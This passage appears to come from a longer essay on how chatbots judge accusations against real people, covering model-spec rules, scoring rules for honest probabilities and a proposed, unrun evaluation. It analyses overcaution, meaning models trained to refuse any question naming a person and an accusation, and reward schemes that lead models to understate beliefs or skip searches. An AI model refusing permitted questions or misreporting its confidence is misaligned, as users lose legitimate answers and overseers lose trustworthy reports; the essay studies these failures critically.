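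OpenAI also told its models that when they weren't sure enough, they should search, hedge or admit that they couldn't answer confidently. It told them to avoid percentages unless the user wanted them, and to keep the facts in an answer the same however the question was worded. If Grok had followed such a rule, it would have mattered less that a user asked whether the picture of Arsen Ostrovsky looked "staged".

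Two examples in the 2025 version involve other people's thoughts. In one, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the approved reply is that the model can't predict this. In the other, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved reply gives reported and possible reasons and notes that neither company has confirmed them, while a reply that dismisses the question as speculation breaks the rules. A question about a named politician falls somewhere between these two cases. The first example is mainly meant to discourage comforting lies, so it isn't a general rule about predicting people.

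OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published the same day, says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Under the new text, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about their uncertainty and consider the circumstances of the people their work affects. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), adds that those people include anyone who appears in the work. Models would therefore give some consideration to an accused senator or neighbour who isn't part of the conversation.

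The new version also requires explicit permission for side effects that harm others more than social norms allow. Because this is now a user-level rule, the permission presumably comes from the user, who isn't the one harmed.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with more emphasis on private information among the reasons for the strictest rules. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

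Some of the new guidance about users would also work well for the people users ask about. Mowshowitz quotes an instruction to GPT not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Likewise, a prediction that a senator would take a bribe doesn't show that she took one.

日本時事新聞 describes an example in which a user who once asked GPT to prevent impulsive orders of sweets now wants a chocolate cake. Ordering it without comment ignores the earlier request, and refusing outright gives that request too much weight. In the approved reply, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception. It treats the user's record as a reason to ask a question, as some of Basu's critics would want the wife who smelled wine on her husband's sleeve to do. When a claim is about the senator, whom a chatbot can't ask, it can look for evidence instead.

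Neither Anthropic's prompt nor the 2025 Model Spec specifies how much a person's record may count towards a verdict on a particular act, whether the model must tell the user that it used the record, or what evidence a model needs before it repeats an accusation. Published accounts of the October 2026 revision describe no such rules. Written rules are also not enough on their own. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

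### Four answers to one question

Suppose Joan Pruitt, an invented state senator, was fined by the state in 2019 for declaring a gift late. A post now claims that she took $20,000 from a road builder before voting to give the firm a contract. A user sends a chatbot a screenshot of the post and asks, "Is this true? Would she do that?"

| Behaviour | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't judge whether a real person did this." |
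| Give a probability | "About 15%." |
| Check direct evidence first and disclose any use of her record | "The gift register lists no payment from this firm, though it shows only what she declared. I found no news report of one. The state fined her in 2019 for declaring a gift late, but I haven't relied on that." |
| Vary the rule by public role and gravity | The same check, because she holds office and the claim concerns her vote, but no statement that she is guilty without a court record or strong reporting |

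Refusal works best when the question is whether a neighbour drinks and drives. There is probably nothing public to find, so any answer would be a guess that could do real damage. Refusal works badly for Pruitt. If she pleaded guilty last week, the chatbot is withholding a public fact about an elected official. If newspapers have already exposed the story as a hoax, refusing leaves her under suspicion for no reason.

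A refusal can also reveal information. In its 2025 rules on confidential instructions, OpenAI wanted a model to refuse in the same way whether or not the user had guessed the instructions correctly, so that the refusal revealed nothing. A refusal to discuss an accusation should likewise reveal nothing about whether it is true. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss 80% of true accusations and 20% of false ones, perhaps because the true ones resemble something in its training data. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so a user who thought an accusation was 15% likely to be true should raise that to 41% after a refusal.

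A probability is useful to people who make many similar decisions. A newsroom with 200 tips and time to investigate 20 could start with the most likely ones, without publishing the probabilities. An ordinary user is more likely to post that "AI gives it a 15% chance", which sounds like a measurement of Pruitt.

The probability a chatbot gives that a post about a senator is true may not measure anything about that senator. If 15% of such posts are true, a chatbot that answers 15% every time is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. But it would give an honest senator and a corrupt one the same number. Digital twins that predicted the typical answer for everyone had the same weakness.

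Checking first is the best of the four for a claim that should have left a trace, such as Maduro's capture or the invented remark about Moldovans and sheep. It fails when the evidence is planted, like the article about Edward Crabtree, or when the wrongdoing is secret, as with bribery. If the chatbot mentions the 2019 fine, a reader may give it far too much weight, as Justice Jackson feared jurors would. But if the chatbot uses the fine without mentioning it, nobody can object. The chatbot may also be wrong when it says it hasn't relied on the fine.

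The reason for the fourth behaviour is that a wrong answer about a senator's vote does a different kind of damage from a wrong answer about a neighbour's drinking. Its weakness is that a private person can quickly become a public figure, as the shopkeeper Ahmed al Ahmed did by the day after the Bondi attack began. A higher standard for grave accusations also tends to favour the accused over the accuser.

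A developer could reduce that problem by applying the higher standard to all of the chatbot's own verdicts. The chatbot would then need strong evidence to state that Pruitt took the money, and equally strong evidence to state that she didn't. It could still report that a named witness had accused her and that she had denied it.

Checking first looks like the best default for claims about officials. The other three approaches work better as exceptions, for requests with nothing to check, users who want a number, and accusations serious enough to need more care.

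### Rewarding an honest probability

Developers shape much of a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which they score its answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Whether this training encourages a model to admit doubt depends on how developers score expressions of doubt.

The out-of-character quotation had a 17% probability of being authentic. If a correct verdict earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model maximizes its expected score by calling every such quotation fake. It will be right 83% of the time, while answering "unsure" would earn nothing.

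The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, works differently:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the model gives, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. For the quotation, three possible answers compare as follows:

| Model's answer | Penalty if genuine | Penalty if forged | Average penalty |
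|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.170 |
| 17% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.141 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

The honest answer does best, and this isn't a feature of the example. If the real probability is q, the average penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model's answer doesn't affect the second part, and the first part is zero only when p equals q. A scoring rule is called proper if the honest probability is always the best answer.

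In this example, the penalty for a flat denial is only 0.029 higher than for an honest answer, which seems too little when the denial could tell a user that a real quotation is fake. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is harsher. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, so a model that gave 0% to a genuine quotation would get an infinite penalty. In practice, a developer would have to cap the penalty, because a single mislabelled training example could otherwise outweigh thousands of good ones.

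A developer might also want to punish false accusations more than other mistakes. Multiplying the penalty by five for every serious claim, whether it turns out true or false, is safe because the model still does best by reporting its actual belief. But if the developer multiplies it only when the accusation turns out to be false, a model that thinks an accusation is 50% likely to be true would get its lowest average penalty by answering 17%, so it would learn to understate its belief. It is better to train the probability to be accurate and put the caution into a separate rule about what the model may tell users.

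Training and testing both require claims that someone has independently established to be true or false. Court records and official transcripts are better sources than fact-checkers' verdicts, which mostly cover dubious claims, and much better than an earlier model's verdicts.

### Rewarding searches and "I can't tell"

The Brier score also measures how much a search could help. A model that honestly reports a probability q without searching can expect a penalty of q(1 − q), and a search that settled the question would remove all of it. That reduces the expected penalty by 0.25 at a probability of 50%, by 0.14 at 17%, and by only 0.002 at odds of 1 to 500.

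If the developer now deducts 0.01 for each search, to save time and computing power, the model will learn to search in the first two cases but not in the third. It will therefore skip the search for the events it rates least likely, which may explain Perplexity's mistake about Maduro.

The calculation is sound except for its odds of 1 to 500. In the earlier example, the odds were already about even because a user was asking about the capture. A model could learn this if its training included many surprising events from after its knowledge cutoff, mixed with invented ones, so that it could tell them apart only by searching. The developer could also stop penalizing searches about recent events and serious accusations.

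Training should reward a model for a better answer and never for the search itself. A model rewarded just for searching may learn to run a search and ignore the results. Some of the training searches should return fabricated pages, so that the model isn't rewarded for repeating the first result either.

A model also needs some reason to admit that it can't tell. OpenAI in 2025 ranked five outcomes from best to worst, but a ranking isn't enough to determine what a model will learn. Both of these invented scoring schemes follow it:

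| Outcome | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 | −0.1 |
| Confident wrong answer | −3 | −0.2 |

Under scheme A, a model does best by giving no answer when it is less than 67% sure, hedging between 67% and 80%, and answering confidently above that. Under scheme B, it should answer every yes–no question confidently, because the more likely of two answers is always at least 50% likely. A chatbot trained on A might tell the user that it can't establish whether Pruitt took the money, while one trained on B would give a firm yes or no.

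### How a model learns to refuse everything

Under Scheme A, the model may learn to decline whenever a request contains a person's name and an accusation, even when it has been given the court judgment. This could happen because most accusations against real people are hard to verify, so the model will often do best during training by not answering.

If developers measure only mistakes, a model that declines most questions can look better than one that gives many more correct answers. Suppose one model answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, while another answers 50 and gets one wrong. The second has an error rate of 2%, compared with 5% for the first, but it gives only 49 correct answers, compared with 760.

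Training models not to discuss people they are unsure about could affect less-documented people most, because models would be unsure about them more often. A chatbot that won't discuss a man can't help him show his employer that a rumour about him is false. ChatGPT's block on the name of Brian Hood, the Australian whistleblower, had much the same effect.

To prevent this, the developer can include many questions that the supplied evidence clearly answers and mark "I can't tell" wrong on those. Abstaining should earn credit only when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Partial answers should also earn credit. For example, a chatbot that can't determine whether a politician made a remark at a private dinner may still be able to find her public speech from the same day.

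### A proposed test

The design that follows is a new construction from published methods, and nobody has run it. It borrows supplied evidence and invented names from Du and colleagues, changes of source from Germani and Spitale, and questions about events after the cutoff from Pęzik and colleagues. Its items combine four factors:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Truth of the claim | True or false |
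| Fit with the person's record | In character or out of character |
| Person | Famous, obscure or invented |
| Evidence supplied | None, weak or strong |

That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. For example, a true, out-of-character claim about a famous person might be that a lifelong opponent of gun control voted for background checks. People who have read about the person but don't know which claims are true would decide which claims are in character. The false claims should include careful inventions as well as absurd ones, because a test with only absurd ones would reward models for trusting their sense of character.

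In tests about real people, strong evidence could be an official transcript that either contains the words or doesn't, and weak evidence could be an anonymous post. Nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio of either, but researchers could set the ratio themselves by using invented people. They could write a page of background about each person, have a computer decide at random whether the claim is true in the story, and then add a witness of known reliability.

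Suppose a weak witness is right 60% of the time and a strong one 99% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. Their reports that it is true have likelihood ratios of 60/40, or 1.5, and 99/1, or 99. From even odds, the correct probabilities are 60% and 99%. The model's response to the evidence is then

response = ln(odds after the evidence / odds before it) / ln(likelihood ratio)

A score of 1 means that the model's answer moved by the right amount in response to the witness, and 0 means that it didn't move. A model that went from 50% to only 80% in response to the strong witness would score ln(4) / ln(99), or about 0.30. This score has a correct value, unlike the susceptibility score, which records only how much the answers move. If a model scored 0.9 for invented people and 0.3 when the same kind of witness described a famous person, it would have a stubborn prior about the famous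 person.

In a name-swap test, moving a true claim from one real politician to another usually makes it false, so researchers can't score both versions against the same answer. With invented people, they can change only the name, and any consistent difference in the model's judgments must come from that change. With real politicians, some difference may be justified when the evidence is weak, because their records differ, but it should almost disappear when the evidence is strong.

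The swaps can also test whether a model is honest about using someone's record. If its verdict regularly changes with the name but it claims not to have used the record, users can't rely on its disclosures.

Another part of the test would mix events from after the model's knowledge cutoff with invented events of the same kind. The model should neither confirm nor deny them when search is off, and should get most of them right when search is on. The researchers should measure the cutoff themselves, since stated dates aren't always reliable, and they would need new events for each model.

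Finally, they would ask about each claim in two ways, "Is this real?" and "Is this fake?", to see whether the wording changes the verdict. The main results would be:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False denials | Share of true claims that the model calls false or fake |
| False affirmations | Share of false claims that the model calls true |
| Missing verdicts | Share of claims on which the model gives no verdict, at each level of evidence |
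| Calibration | Among claims given about 20%, the share that are true, and likewise for other probabilities |
| Effect of the name | Change in the verdict or probability when only the name changes |
| Response to evidence | The formula above |

The third measure is needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero on the first two. Human raters would have to read the replies to distinguish a denial, such as "That didn't happen", from a statement like "I found no report of this". The researchers should ask for probabilities in separate conversations, because a model may answer differently when it has to produce a number than when it is chatting with a user.

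### How many claims it needs

Suppose a model falsely denies 10% of true claims about obscure people and 5% of true claims about famous people. A small test could easily miss this difference or find one that isn't there. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of claims needed in each group is approximately

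n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.05, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. Only true claims count toward this total, because a model can only falsely deny a claim that is true.

| False denials in the two groups | True claims needed in each group |
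|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | About 200 |
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |
| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |

Better models make fewer mistakes, so testing them takes more claims. To compare famous, obscure and invented people at each level of evidence, the researchers would need 430 true claims in each of nine groups, or 3,870 in total. Adding the same number of false claims would bring the test to 7,740 conversations, fewer than half the number of texts that Desai and colleagues used to test whether models could name authors.

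The formula assumes that the claims are independent. Ten claims about one person aren't, because a model that has the wrong idea of her may get several of them wrong. The usual correction multiplies the number of claims by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of claims per person and r is the correlation between results for the same person. With ten claims each and a correlation of 0.1, the 430 become about 820, which would take 82 people. Asking the same question ten times doesn't help much either, since it measures how consistent the model is on that claim and not how it does on others.

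Name-swap tests need fewer claims because they compare the model's answers to the same claim under two names. Suppose a model denies 3% of true claims under both names, 7% only under the first and 2% only under the second. It again denies 10% in total under the first name and 5% under the second, but about 280 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

With 36 combinations and several measures, some differences will look significant by chance. The researchers should therefore choose a few main comparisons before they begin and publish that choice.

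### Protecting the people in the test

A test that uses false accusations could spread them. If researchers published a list of invented crimes attributed to real people, search engines could index it, later models could train on it, and someone might quote an item without saying it was false.

Researchers don't need consent from famous people to use their votes and speeches in a test. For false claims about them, the researchers could use hoaxes that fact-checkers have already exposed or invent harmless errors, such as naming the wrong university for a speech, so they don't need to make up a crime for a real politician.

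The obscure people in the test should be volunteers. Each could supply ten true facts about themselves that aren't online and approve ten harmless false claims. They would need to know which companies' systems would receive the facts and claims, and whether those companies might keep or train on them. They should be able to withdraw before the test starts, since withdrawing later might not help. Researchers should leave out facts about a volunteer's former husband or boss unless that person also agrees.

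Serious accusations should involve only invented people, and even their names need checking, because a made-up embezzler called David Mayer would share his name with many real men. The researchers could publish the design, the results and a few samples, and keep the remaining items private. That would protect the volunteers and stop developers from training models on the answers.

Because of these limits, the test would include no real, obscure person facing a grave accusation, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen did when ChatGPT called him a murderer. Results from invented people may not carry over to someone like him, and volunteers are people who don't mind a chatbot discussing them. But the researchers could ask each chatbot who the volunteers are, as Holmen asked about himself, and count how often it invents a crime. Nobody would have to write a false accusation for this, though the researchers should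 warn volunteers beforehand that they might read one.
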